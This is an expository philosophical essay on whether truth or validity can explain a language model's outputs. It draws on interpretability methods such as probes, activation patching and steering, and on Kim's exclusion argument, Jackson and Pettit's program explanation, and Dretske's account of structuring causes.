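# Explaining neural network behaviour by internal features that track semantic or logical properties

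## The question and the terms it needs

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks produce their outputs, and many of its explanations cite meaning or logic. For example, researchers might explain that a language model answered "no" because it registered that a statement was false, or that it accepted a conclusion because it registered that the argument was valid. Yet a network works by arithmetic on lists of numbers, and a person could carry out that arithmetic without knowing what "true" or "valid" mean. This raises the question of whether truth or validity explains anything about the output, or whether these are just convenient labels for numbers that alone determine it. Philosophers have argued since at least the 1960s about a closely related question about beliefs and brain processes, and most of the useful tools come from that debate.

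Suppose someone asks a model whether Paris is in Italy, the model answers "no", and we explain this by saying that it registered that the statement "Paris is in Italy" was false. This explanation combines, without distinguishing them, an activation pattern (some numbers inside the model), a property that the pattern tracks (the statement's being false) and an output (the word "no"). The pattern tracks falsity if its values vary reliably with whether the statement is false, but that alone doesn't make the pattern a cause of anything. Only the pattern and the output are events in the computer, since falsity is a property of the statement and depends on where Paris is.

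Philosophers call an internal pattern that represents something a "vehicle", and what it represents its "content". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that interpretability researchers often use "feature" for both, so the word can mean a direction inside the model or what that direction represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. From here on, "feature" always means the vehicle.

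### Activations, directions and superposition

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. One common function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The activations are the units' values for a particular input, so they change from sentence to sentence. A language model takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each token that might come next.

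The activations of a layer with *d* units form a list of *d* numbers, or a point in *d*-dimensional space. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) divides a network into two parts at such a layer. The upstream part turns an input *s* into activations *h(s)*, and the downstream part turns *h(s)* into the output.

A feature is usually a direction in this space. Its value is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by the matching entry of the direction. With activations (2, −1, 0.5) and direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), the value is 1.2 + 0 + 0.4 = 1.6. If the value is high for true statements and low for false ones, the feature tracks truth, at least on the statements tested.

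Many researchers treat features as directions rather than single units because they suspect that networks store features in superposition, with each feature spread over many units and each unit taking part in many features. This is possible because a space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at exact right angles, but for many more that are almost at right angles. As a crude example, a layer of two units can hold three directions at 120 degrees from one another. When one feature is active at strength 1, the other two read −0.5, and a ReLU in the next layer sets those readings to zero. When two are active at once, each reads at half strength. Storing more features than there are units causes this kind of interference, and it also means that switching off one unit will usually disturb several features.

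The view that features are directions is an uncertain working assumption. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of methods for reading and controlling internal states, lists it with the assumptions that a concept sits in a single layer and keeps the same form across contexts. Critics have attacked these assumptions, and a concept may have no single representation. How finely to divide features is also uncertain. Williams and colleagues describe how the number and fineness of the features found by one popular method depend on settings the experimenter chooses, so the phrase "the truth feature" obscures some choices.

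### Probes, interchange interventions and steering

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off the activations. They collect statements with known labels, record the activations for each, fit the probe on some of the statements and test it on the rest. Harding ties success at this to information theory. The information that activations *h* carry about a property *Z* is

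*I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)*,

where *H(Z)* is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and *H(Z | h)* the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations. A probe's average error (its cross-entropy loss) can't fall below that remaining uncertainty. If half the statements are true, *H(Z)* is 1 bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits guarantees at least 0.8 bits of information.

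A probe's success doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe recovers. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond and then, with the right apparatus, working out the word from the ripples. The word can be recovered even though the pond doesn't represent it. A probe may also pick up a proxy property that happens to correlate with truth in the data used.

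To find what causes a network's behaviour, researchers have to change its activations. In an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, they run the network on one input but replace part of its activations with the values that part takes on another input. Suppose the model is asked whether "Paris is in Italy" is true, and they paste in values from "Paris is in France". If the answer changes from "no" to "yes", the pasted part carries a difference that matters to the answer. One such pair isn't enough to tell which difference matters, since the two statements differ in both country and truth value. Separating these takes many pairs, including some in which the country changes but the truth value does not. One advantage of the method is that the pasted values are ones the network produces for some input.

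In steering, researchers add or remove a chosen direction in a network's activations and observe the output. If adding a "falsity" direction changes the answer from "yes" to "no", then adding that direction is enough to change the answer. But a large addition can produce activations that no ordinary input would, so the result may reveal little about how the network normally works. The direction may also only promote the word "no". Researchers can check this by asking the model whether the statement is *false*, since adding the direction should then produce "yes" if it represents falsity.

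### When a state represents a property

Harding asks what it takes for a pattern of activations to represent a property, and sets three conditions. She uses "represent" in a deliberately thin sense, which concerns what a component of a system contributes to a task and leaves aside whether the model believes anything. In her toy example, BERT, an early language model, wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb.

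The information condition requires that the activations carry information about the property, as when a probe can use them to tell nouns from verbs. The use condition requires that the system use this information for its task. For example, erasing the noun–verb information makes its judgements of grammar worse. Misrepresentation requires that the state could be wrong about an input, as when the activations mark "waltzes" as a verb where it is a noun.

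Most of the difficulty comes from the use condition. Nobody knows how the downstream layers decode the activations, so Harding uses probes as a substitute for them. An intervention counts as erasing the information only if it makes every successful and suitably simple probe for the property less certain and leaves the probes for all other properties roughly unchanged. Her example is a model that has to choose between "waves" and "wave" in "The man with the children … at us". Suppose researchers erase the information about singular and plural, and the model loses its preference for "waves". This is evidence that the model used that information, but the same intervention may also have scrambled its information about which word depends on which, and that could explain the lost preference instead. Superposition makes such side effects plausible, and Harding admits that real experiments will only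 approximate the ideal.

Harding tests for misrepresentation in the opposite direction, by pushing the activation towards the correct label and leaving everything else alone, which should improve the output. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions similar to information and use but drops the misrepresentation condition. Its reason is that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, so a test for representation need not include that condition. Harding offers her conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a definition. The possibility of error seems worth keeping for truth and validity, because a state that could never be wrong about whether a statement is false would be hard to distinguish from one that tracks whatever sets it off.

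### The exclusion argument

Suppose a feature passes all these tests. One can still ask what is left for truth to do. Jaegwon Kim raised the question about a person climbing a ladder in *Mechanism, purpose, and explanatory exclusion* (2010), an essay that first appeared in 1989. Can the same climb have an explanation from physiology and another from the climber's goals and beliefs? Norman Malcolm had answered no in 1968, and Kim developed the worry into what philosophers call the exclusion argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* sets it out as four principles, each plausible, that seem unable to be true together. For the model and Paris they become:

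1. The model's registering the statement as false caused the answer "no".
2. The activations at that layer, given the weights above it, were sufficient for the answer.
3. Registering a statement as false is not the same thing as having those particular activations.
4. No event has more than one sufficient cause at a time, unless independent processes happen to converge on it.

Whoever accepts the last three has to give up the first.

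For the brain, the second premise rests on the successes of physics and neuroscience. For a network it is close to a plain fact, because anyone who has the activations and the weights can compute the rest. (If the program then picks its next token at random, the activations fix the probabilities, and the argument works equally well with probabilities.) The third premise rests on the variety of patterns in which the same state can occur. "Paris is in Italy" and "Seven is an even number" produce different activations in the same layer, and another model may have a layer of a different width. Each list of activations is a realiser of the state, the particular pattern by which it is present on one occasion, and no single list is identical to the state.

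The last premise makes an exception for effects produced by two independent processes, as when a lit match and a bolt of lightning reach a house together and it burns down. The exception doesn't apply to the network, because the registering depends on the numbers and so the two aren't independent.

*Do Causal Powers Drain Away?* (Block, 2003) shows where the competition arises. *M* is the registering, and *P* is the activations that realise it. Some layers later, the model is in another state, *M\**, such as a leaning towards "no", which is realised by *P\**. *P* produces *P\** by arithmetic. *M\** is present because *P\** is, so *M* can bring about *M\** only by bringing about *P\**. *M* and *P* are then competing candidates for the cause of the same effect, and Kim attributes that effect to *P*.

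Block thinks the argument proves too much. If a sufficient cause at one level rules out causes at the level above, then physiology rules out mental causes, molecules rule out physiological ones, and so on down. If physics turned out to have no bottom level, nothing would cause anything, so whether cancer ever causes death would depend on an open question in physics. The objection is even stronger for networks, because an activation is itself a higher-level property. Different chips can hold the same number in different physical states. A sceptic who uses the argument to reject truth as a cause in favour of the numbers must therefore reject the numbers too.

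That is a good reason to distrust the fourth premise, but it doesn't yet show what truth or validity contributes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) makes the same point about mental properties: even people who are sure that these properties matter need to explain how they could. Program explanation and structural explanation are two attempts to do so, while rival views appeal only to difference-making or deny that content has any causal role.

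### Properties outside the network

One possible reply to Kim is that the falsity of the statement may have caused the activations, which then caused the answer. The exclusion principle allows this because it concerns causes at one time, and falsity would be an earlier cause.

The model's input is a string of tokens. If Paris had become part of Italy this morning, the model would still answer "no" to the statement "Paris is in Italy", because its input and weights would be the same, though the statement would now be true. Truth depends on the world outside the network. So does reference, because "Paris" refers to a city partly through the history of how people have used the name.

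The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with two examples from the philosopher Fred Dretske. A soprano's high note may have a meaning, but it shatters a glass because of its acoustic properties. Similarly, a coin is a quarter because a United States mint produced it, but a vending machine reacts only to the coin's intrinsic make-up, so a decent counterfeit would work equally well. If the model is like the vending machine, falsity plays no more part in its answer than the mint plays in the release of a chocolate bar. However, vending machines rely on objects with that make-up almost always being quarters, and training may rely on similar regularities in text.

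Logical properties are somewhat less problematic. Whether two items in the input are the same, or whether an argument has a valid form, depends on relations within the input, not on geography. Even so, the activations alone may not be enough to establish that a token stands for the number seven or for "not".

### What the explanation would have to add

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, hold that a causal explanation identifies what made the difference to an outcome, answers questions about what would have happened otherwise, and allows some control, at least in principle. To explain a network's answers by its tracking of truth, we must first rule out properties that merely correlate with truth. If the false statements in an experiment also seldom appear in print, the hypothesis that the network registers how unusual a statement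 is predicts the same answers as the hypothesis that it registers truth. Separating the two requires testing common falsehoods and unusual truths.

An explanation needs two sorts of what-if claim. The first is that the model would have said "yes" if the statement had been true, which holds for any accurate model, regardless of its internals. The second is that the answer would have changed if the feature's value had been different and the other activations the same, which holds even for a direction that merely promotes the word "no". The explanation gains support from the combination, in which the feature follows the truth of the statement and the answer follows the feature.

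The explanation must then contain something that the list of activations does not. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) grant that an entire language model could be written out as a single enormous function, but they hold that this would be useless for explaining what the model does in a specific context. They use the term "re-description fallacy" for the idea that words like "matrix multiplication" settle what a model can or can't do. The activations for "Paris is in Italy" entail the model's answer to that one question, but they don't show what this statement has in common with the next false one, whose activations are quite different, or which changes to the numbers would have left the "no" in place. An explanation that cites falsity makes a claim about both, and that claim can be wrong. For example, if the feature stayed low for false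 statements about arithmetic, "false" would be the wrong word for what it tracks.

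## Program explanation

According to the view called program explanation, a property can help to explain an effect without helping to produce it, provided that its presence ensures that something produces the effect. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit introduced the idea in 1988 to solve a problem about beliefs, and generalized it in a 1990 paper, *Program Explanation*. On this view, an explanation that cites falsity is valuable because of what it implies about other false statements.

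### Relevance without efficacy

One of Jackson and Pettit's examples is a closed flask that cracks when the water in it boils. The boiling explains the crack, but so does the fact that one particular molecule hit the glass hard enough to break a bond in its surface. Jackson and Pettit ask how both explanations can be good ones.

Their argument assumes that a causal explanation has to cite a property that is relevant to the effect. The water's temperature is relevant to the flask cracking, but its having come from the kitchen tap is not. They also assume that properties at more than one level can be relevant, such as the water's temperature and the momentum of a single molecule. Finally, they assume that a property is efficacious if an instance of it helps to produce the effect, and does so because it is an instance of that property. The temperature doesn't seem to meet this standard. It can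 crack the flask only if some molecule does, but it neither sets that molecule moving beforehand nor acts alongside it as a second force on the glass.

These claims are consistent unless we add that a property is relevant *only if* it is efficacious, which would make the temperature both relevant and irrelevant. Jackson and Pettit reject this condition. They hold that the temperature is relevant because, in boiling water, some molecule is all but certain to hit the glass hard enough to crack it. If the molecule that cracked the flask had missed, another would have cracked it.

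The word "program" comes from an analogy with software, as Macdonald and Macdonald (2007), in *Beyond Program Explanation*, explain. Running a computer program brings suitable electrical events into play in the machine, but the program isn't one more electrical event among them. (The term has nothing special to do with the code that runs a neural network.)

The 1988 paper borrows another example from Hilary Putnam. A rigid cubical peg, one inch on each side, won't go into a round hole one inch across, though it fits a square hole one inch high. In principle, a physicist could work out which paths the peg can take from its particles and the laws governing them. Another explanation is that the peg is rigid and the diagonal of its face is about 1.41 inches. *Causal Explanation in the Special Sciences* (Demeter 2002) interprets the example to mean that the geometry supplies information missing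 from the particle-level explanation, although the particles do all the blocking. The geometric explanation covers every rigid peg of that shape, whatever the material.

Pettit also gives the example of an eraser that bends because it is elastic. Its elasticity ensures that it has some molecular structure that lets it bend, and that structure produces the bending. Macdonald and Macdonald point out that the eraser, unlike the flask, is a case of a property and its realiser. The molecule that cracks the flask is a tiny part of what makes the water boil, whereas the eraser's elasticity consists, on this occasion, in its molecular structure. A network resembles the eraser because the model's registering a statement as false consists, on a given occasion, in the activation pattern.

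Strictly speaking, efficacy might belong only to the properties of basic physics. Demeter notes that Jackson and Pettit therefore allow a relative reading, on which neurological properties count as efficacious relative to mental ones, biochemical properties relative to neurological ones, and so on down. This reading suits networks, where activations count as efficacious relative to the properties they track, even though voltages in a chip realise the activations. It also avoids Block's worry about causal efficacy draining away, since it doesn't require physics to have a bottom level.

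### What a state represents

Program explanation grew out of a problem about mental content. Jackson and Pettit's 1988 paper, *Functionalism and Broad Content*, concerns beliefs whose content depends partly on how things are outside the believer. Putnam had made such "broad" content familiar with a story about Twin Earth, where the liquid people call "water" is a different substance from ours. A person on Earth and a physical duplicate on Twin Earth would be thinking about different liquids. Broad content is awkward for functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever occupies a certain causal role, because what occupies the role seems to be inside the head.

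According to Demeter, Jackson and Pettit answer that the belief is causally relevant and the brain state is efficacious. Having the belief depends on both the brain and some facts about the environment. Whenever these are in place, some brain state is available to move the body, so having the belief ensures that something produces the behaviour.

Suppose an exact duplicate of our language model existed on a distant planet where "Paris" names another city. Given the sentence "Paris is in Italy", the duplicate would go through the same activations and answer "no", but its state would be about the other city. So if we count the content as part of the state, a realiser of the state is a pair (*h*, *w*), where *h* is an activation pattern and *w* is the set of facts that determine what the pattern is about. The content programs for the answer if every such pair contains a pattern that leads to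 "no".

*w* contributes nothing to this guarantee. The same patterns would lead to "no" whatever they were about, so a narrower property, defined by the activations alone, gives the same guarantee. Jackson and Pettit can accept this, since relevance in their sense never required a property to add causal influence of its own. But it limits what the 1988 argument can establish for networks. If researchers can pick out the right patterns by saying "the feature's value is above 1.5", they can explain the "no" without mentioning falsity. They would still have to explain why the value exceeds 1.5 for "Paris is in Italy" and "Seven is an even number" but not for their true counterparts, and it seems hard to do that without mentioning falsity.

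One might also treat the falsity of the statement itself as the programming property. On this view, any false statement of a certain kind produces some pattern that leads to "no". This guarantee depends on the facts staying roughly as they were when people wrote the training text, so it would fail if, for example, Paris became part of Italy.

### The condition stated exactly

Under the definition in Pettit's *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem* (2017), a higher-level property programs for an effect when its actual realiser at any lower level gives rise to a realiser of the effect, and any other possible realiser at that level would have done the same.

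Fix a lower level, and let *R(P)* be the set of possible realisers of the property *P* at that level and *R(E)* the set of realisers of the effect *E*. If *r₀* is the actual realiser of *P*, then *P* programs for *E* when

1. *r₀* produces a member of *R(E)*, and
2. every *r* in *R(P)* would, in the same circumstances, produce a member of *R(E)*.

For a network, the level is the activations in some layer. Let *g* be the function by which the downstream layers map these activations to output probabilities. The effect *E* might be that "no" is the most probable next word, which many different lists of probabilities would realise. The condition is then that *g(h₀)* is in *R(E)* for the actual activation pattern *h₀*, and that *g(h)* is in *R(E)* for every *h* in *R(P)*.

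The phrase "in the same circumstances" matters when the realiser is only part of a layer, such as the activations at one token. Later layers also take input from the other tokens, so whether the guarantee holds depends on what those tokens contribute.

Researchers also have to decide which patterns belong to *R(P)* without looking at the output. If they count a pattern as registering falsity only when it leads to "no", every pattern in the set leads to "no" by definition, and they have discovered nothing. They can avoid this by fixing the feature and its threshold on one collection of statements and testing the guarantee on another.

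### Which patterns count as possible

For a network, "possible realiser" has at least three readings. It could cover the patterns that researchers saw on their test inputs, the patterns that some input could produce, or every list of *d* numbers on which the feature's value is high enough. Each set contains the one before it, so moving to a larger set can turn a pass into a failure but not the reverse.

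For example, imagine a layer of two units with activations (*a*, *b*). The property *P*, registering a statement as false, is present when *a* is at least 1. The layers above give "no" when *a* − *b* is positive and "yes" otherwise. On every test statement, *b* lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so all the patterns with *P* give "no" and *P* passes. But suppose a false statement written entirely in capitals would produce (1.5, 2). *P* is present, but *a* − *b* is −0.5, so the model answers "yes". *P* therefore fails if we count every pattern that an input could produce. It also fails if we count arbitrary vectors, such as (2, 100), which perhaps no input would produce.

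If arbitrary activation vectors are allowed, a feature will almost always fail to program for the answer. Suppose the network answers "no" when a weighted sum *w·h* of the activations exceeds some threshold, and *P* is present when the feature's value *v·h* exceeds another. Unless *w* and *v* lie along the same line, *w·h* changes along some direction at right angles to *v*. Moving the activations far enough in that direction changes the answer to "yes" without changing the feature's value. In such a network, only the direction from which the output is read directly can program for "no", and that direction may do nothing except promote the word "no". A test that only such directions can pass is no use for finding out whether a network uses truth.

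The set of observed patterns has the opposite weakness. It can pass by luck, or because all the test statements had the same format, as in the two-unit example.

The remaining option, the patterns that some input could produce, seems the best choice. When we say that pain makes people groan, we are talking about states that a nervous system can get into, and nobody would dispute the claim by writing down a list of firing rates that would have some other result. Harding's information condition also supports this choice. A vector that no input produces carries no information about any statement, so it is doubtful whether it registers anything as false.

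Even this set is usually too broad, because inputs include strings of random characters that the explanation isn't meant to cover. It makes sense to restrict it to inputs of a stated kind, such as short factual statements in English. The restricted set is still too large to check in full. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, and although only a small fraction of them are English statements, researchers can only sample these or search them for exceptions.

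Experiments that alter activations may also push them outside the set, as steering does when it adds a large vector. Interchange interventions are less likely to do this, but they still can, because they paste values from one input into a layer computed from another, and there may be no single input that produces the combination. If the combination breaks the guarantee, researchers still need to find an ordinary input that breaks it.

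### A guarantee with exceptions

Suppose researchers collect 1,000 activation patterns that realise *P*, all from short factual statements, and find that 940 of them lead to "no". Under Pettit's 2017 definition, *P* doesn't program for "no", because 60 possible realisers would have led to a different answer.

Pettit's earlier definition, in his 1993 book *The Common Mind* (quoted by Macdonald and Macdonald), is more lenient. It requires that the realisers, "or at least most of them", generally produce the effect, and the higher-level property need only make it probable that a suitable producer is present. A rate of 94% satisfies both conditions. The actual realiser must still produce the effect, so *P* does not program for the effect on the 60 other occasions.

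The lenient definition seems more sensible for networks, since few trained networks behave without exception. Even in the boiling water example, the flask is only overwhelmingly likely to crack. However, this definition makes the rate part of the explanation, and a rate of 94% means little without a comparison. If the model also answers "no" to 94% of true statements, *P* doesn't help explain why it answered "no". If it answers "no" to only 5% of them, the rate rises from 5% to 94% when *P* is present.

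It also matters whether the 60 exceptions have something in common. If 55 of them come from statements containing "not", and no other statement in the sample contains it, then the rate without those statements is 940 out of 945, or 99.5%, and the researchers have learned something about where the guarantee holds. They should confirm it on new statements, because dividing a sample finely enough can remove all the exceptions. If the exceptions are scattered instead, the explanation of any one "no" is incomplete. It leaves open why this pattern was among the 940 and not the 60, and answering that requires going back to the numbers.

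If the 1,000 patterns are a random draw, the true rate probably lies between about 92.5% and 95.5%. Even 1,000 successes out of 1,000 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, so a sample can refute the strict guarantee but can't prove it. A 94% guarantee is still programming in Pettit's probabilistic sense, provided that researchers report it alongside the rate when *P* is absent.

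### Guarantees that explain nothing

Critics have argued that invariance across realisers is neither necessary nor sufficient for causal relevance. It isn't necessary if a property can be causally relevant to an effect that some of its realisers wouldn't produce. The lenient definition mostly avoids this problem because it allows exceptions, such as the 60 above.

The claim that invariance isn't sufficient is harder to answer. If a model answers "no" to everything, every realiser of every property leads to "no", so the statement's being false programs for the answer, and so does its containing the letter *e*. Invariance is also preserved when a property is made more specific. If all patterns that register a false statement lead to "no", then so do all patterns that register a false statement about a capital city, even though being about a capital makes no difference to the answer.

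Pettit also requires a programming property to be "significant", which might help. As Macdonald and Macdonald describe it, the eraser's elasticity fails this requirement because someone who knew the molecular structure could infer that the eraser was elastic. By the same standard, "the feature's value is above 1.5" would be insignificant, since anyone who has the activations can calculate it. "The model registers the statement as false" is a better candidate, because no one can tell from the numbers alone what they are about. But the requirement doesn't help with the model that always answers "no". For that case, we need to know what happens when the property is absent, and the program condition doesn't cover this.

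Another supposed counterexample is the early computer game Pong, in which a dot bounces off a paddle. The dot always rebounds when it touches the paddle, so the contact seems to program for the rebound. But the machine's hidden calculations produce both the contact and the rebound, and the images on the screen don't act on each other.

A network could contain something similar if one layer held two copies of a falsity signal and later layers read only one of them. The unread copy would be high whenever the model was about to answer "no". Whether it satisfies the program condition depends on what we count as its realiser. The condition fails if the realiser is only the part of the layer that holds the unread copy, because that part has no effect on the answer. It may hold if the realiser is the whole layer, which also includes the copy that later layers read. Researchers can avoid mistakenly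 treating the unread copy as explaining the answer by identifying the smallest part of the activations that realises the property and changing only that part. Changing the unread copy would not affect the answer.

### Information and causation

Kim raised a different objection to program explanation, which Demeter sets out in detail. For Kim, an explanation is causal only if the events it cites stand in a real causal relation. Citing a property that has no causal role can at best give information about the actual causes. Kim also thought program explanation was much the same as his own idea of "supervenient causation". In supervenient causation, one higher-level state causes another if the lower-level state that determines the first causes the lower-level state that determines the second.

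Demeter denies that program explanation and Kim's supervenient causation are the same idea, arguing that Kim builds his world entirely from the intrinsic properties of things, while Jackson and Pettit let mental states depend on the environment too. A simpler difference is that Kim's definition mentions only the actual realisers. Suppose the pattern for "Paris is in Italy" produced a leaning towards "no", but the other 999 patterns in the sample produced a leaning towards "yes". Registering falsity would still be a supervenient cause on that one occasion, but it wouldn't program for anything.

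In reply to Kim, Demeter proposes that a cause is something that raises the chance of its effect, and that a mental state and the brain state behind it raise that chance by different amounts. He concludes that neither deprives the other of its causal power. He thinks it too easy to reply, following the philosopher David Lewis, that all causal explanation gives information about causes, because this would make Kim's supervenient causes explanatory as well.

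This doesn't carry over well to networks. In the invented sample, the chance of "no" is 94% given *P*, but either 100% or zero given the exact pattern and the weights. The 94% is an average over patterns. It differs from the exact figure because "registers the statement as false" leaves out detail, and leaving out detail doesn't give the model a second causal power.

So Kim seems to be right that program explanations convey information. I dispute only the word "merely". A complete account of the particles in one wooden peg explains why that peg stuck, but it leaves out the fact that a steel one would have stuck too. Likewise, when we ask why the model answers "no" both to "Paris is in Italy" and to "Seven is an even number", we are asking for information about other realisers.

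### What "ensuring" amounts to

Macdonald and Macdonald object to Pettit's central claim, that the presence of the higher-level property non-causally ensures that a suitable lower-level property is present. If these are two separate events, they argue, the natural way for one to ensure the other is to cause it. Several theories of causation have the same implication. On James Woodward's, for example, *X* causes *Y* roughly when some intervention on *X* would change *Y*, and intervening on the higher-level property would change the effect. Pettit's only reason for calling the relation non-causal would then be to avoid having two causes.

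They also ask him why all the realisers of a belief produce the right behaviour. Pettit answers that evolution, and perhaps culture, designed us that way. But natural selection works through the effects that properties have, so Macdonald and Macdonald think this answer restores the causal power he had removed. In a network, training takes the place of evolution and culture. It adjusts the weights according to errors in the output, which is a causal process that the program condition does not describe.

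Their own solution is that a single event has both properties. A red box is coloured simply by being red, and nobody thinks its being coloured is a further event that competes with its being red. Similarly, a thought of Vienna might be a thought of Vienna simply by being a certain neurochemical event. The mental event would then be the physical event, and so equally efficacious.

This solution works well for a feature's value. When the activations (2, −1, 0.5) give a value of 1.6 along some direction, having that value isn't a second event in the computer. The layer can't have the value without having some list of activations that gives it, and the "ensuring" is just arithmetic. The solution less obviously covers what the feature represents, but the coin in the vending machine suggests that it can, since one disc of metal is both a quarter and an object of a certain weight.

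Pettit objected that this makes a belief relevant only because it is a brain state, and not because it is that belief. Macdonald and Macdonald reply that he confuses whether an event is efficacious with which of its properties explain the effect. They imagine a window that shatters when anything heavier than 5 pounds hits it. When a 7-pound rock hits the window, that single event involves both the rock's weighing over 5 pounds and its weighing over 2 pounds. But its weighing over 2 pounds doesn't explain the shattering, because some rocks that weigh over 2 pounds would have bounced off.

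This reason is very close to the program condition. Weighing over 5 pounds guarantees the result whatever the exact weight, but weighing over 2 pounds doesn't. So even if the Macdonalds are right that Pettit misdescribed how the higher property relates to its realiser, they still rely on something like his condition to say which properties are explanatory. A researcher can therefore use the condition without deciding whether registering falsity and having certain activations are one event or two.

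In 2017, Pettit compared programming with difference-making, which Christian List and Peter Menzies had used to answer Kim. In his terms, a property makes a difference when its presence programs for the effect and its absence programs for the effect's absence. He argues that programming alone deals with the exclusion problem more simply. This seems right for that problem, because Kim's principle forbids two sufficient causes working at once, and a property that only guarantees that a producing cause is present doesn't conflict with that cause, whatever happens when the property is absent. Explaining a particular output requires more, as the example of the model that always answers "no" showed, so it is worth keeping the comparison with cases where the property is absent as well as the program condition.

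The program condition holds for a particular network if and only if the same output would have followed from all, or nearly all, of the other activation patterns that realise the property and that inputs of the relevant kind could produce.

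## Structural explanation

Suppose the activation patterns for "Paris is in Italy", "Seven is an even number" and hundreds of other false statements nearly all lead a model to answer "no". The program condition then holds, but this leaves open why such different patterns lead to the same answer. A structural explanation accounts for this by citing the network's organisation or the process that produced it.

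"Structural explanation" has several uses. In social science it usually means an explanation that cites institutions, incentives or norms, and Ross (2023) describes a debate over whether these factors or the details of individuals explain more. *Social structural explanation* gives the example of white American communities whose strict land-use rules price out people of colour. Residents may support the rules because they hold racist beliefs or only because they want stable property values, and segregation persists in either case.

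Two forms of structural explanation are relevant to neural networks. A historical explanation describes how the network came to be wired so that a particular state causes a particular output. A present-tense explanation cites an internal organisation that underlies a whole pattern of outputs, however that organisation arose.

Philosophers disagree about whether the present-tense form differs from program explanation. In *Structural explanation in social theory* (1992), Pettit and Jackson treat structural explanations as program explanations. On their view, the land-use rules more or less ensure segregation but leave open which attitudes bring it about, much as boiling ensures that some molecule or other cracks the flask. *A modest proposal for interpreting structural explanations* (1998) objects that this offers no important new account of how social science can have a place alongside physics.

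Programming for an output is worth distinguishing from having a common mechanism, because a network can have either without the other. Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 false statements, with a separate set of weights for each. If researchers count all 1,000 activation patterns as realisers of one state, that state programs for "no", although the answers share no mechanism. Conversely, a single mechanism may handle all the statements, while other parts of the network override it often enough that "no" is not guaranteed.

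### Triggering and structuring causes

Fred Dretske developed the historical form in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He wanted to show how the content of a belief could help explain what a person does, even if neurons move the muscles. Ludwig (1993) sets out the argument in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* before criticising it. The question "Why did my arm rise?" is about an event, whereas "Why did I raise my arm?" is about a process in which an internal state *C* causes a movement *M*. A triggering cause starts this process now. A structuring cause is whatever made the system such that *C* causes *M* rather than another movement or none.

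When a thermostat turns on the heater because the temperature has dropped below 68 degrees Fahrenheit, the drop is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is what somebody once did to connect the thermostat to the heater instead of the washing machine. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, imagine a house where the thermostat opens the garage door on warm days. A visitor could trace the current from the bent metal strip to the motor and still not know why anyone had connected them. The reason might have been to cool the house, let the dog out, or amuse the owner.

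Meaning helps explain why the connection exists. In Dretske's terms, a state indicates a condition if it reliably occurs only when the condition holds, as a wide tree ring indicates a year of vigorous growth. An engineer builds the metal strip into the thermostat because its curvature indicates the temperature, and this gives the strip the function of indicating the temperature. But the engineer has beliefs of her own, so this example can't explain how meaning comes to influence behaviour in the first place.

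Dretske therefore needs a case without a designer, and he finds one in conditioning. A rat gets food if it presses a lever while a light is on. A state of its brain already indicates that the light is on, but at first this state doesn't cause pressing. After some presses have brought food, it gradually comes to do so. Food came only when the light was on, so the state came to cause pressing because it indicated the light. Dretske calls this recruitment, and he holds that a recruited state represents what it indicated. The state can also be wrong, for instance if a faulty nerve sets it off in the dark, so his account allows for the misrepresentation that Harding required.

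On this account, the activations for "Paris is in Italy" trigger the language model's "no". The structuring cause is the training that made a high value of the feature produce a "no". If training did so because the feature tracked falsity, then falsity helps to explain why a high value has this effect, and it doesn't compete with the activations as a cause of the particular answer. Likewise, the designers of the vending machine made it react to a particular make-up because objects with that make-up are nearly always quarters.

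### Objections to Dretske

Some critics deny that indication explains even a thermostat's behaviour. Manufacturers choose a strip whose curvature changes in step with the temperature, so that it closes the circuit at a chosen point. A strip that the room reliably warmed but that kept its shape would be useless, while one that merely happened to bend in step with the temperature would work perfectly well. The critics conclude that the orderly correspondence between curvature and temperature explains the thermostat's behaviour, rather than the causal link.

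This seems right about causation, but it does little harm if indication is just strong correlation, as Lockery and Stich define it. It also implies that information about falsity somewhere in a network layer won't explain the output unless it is in a form that later layers can use, such as a value that rises and falls with the property.

Ludwig raises a more serious objection, which concerns timing. By Dretske's definition, *C* represents a condition *F* only if *C* came to cause movement because it indicated *F*. So by the time *C* represents anything, it already causes *M*, and its representing *F* can't be the reason why it came to do so. The reason is that it *indicated* *F* in the past. If we take the sentence "*C* causes *M* because *C* represents *F*" and write out the definition in full, we get

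*C* causes *M* because (*C* causes some movement because *C* indicated *F*).

Whatever explains why *C* causes *M* must also explain why *C* causes some movement. So the whole fact stated in brackets would have to explain why *C* causes some movement. But according to the definition, a different fact explains this, namely that *C* indicated *F*. Dretske could avoid this problem by equating representation with past indication, but then nearly everything would represent something, since almost any object that has lasted a while has indicated something.

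Dretske replied, in a comment at a 1991 conference, that citing the content points us to the past indication, which is the genuine cause. Ludwig finds this implausible and asks why we shouldn't just cite the past indication. For networks we can do that with fairly little loss. We would then say that the feature affects the answer because it tracked falsity in the training data, which requires no view about what the feature represents now. But this explanation would stay the same even if the feature had since stopped tracking falsity. It therefore explains the connection between the feature and "no" without showing that the falsity of today's statement matters to today's answer.

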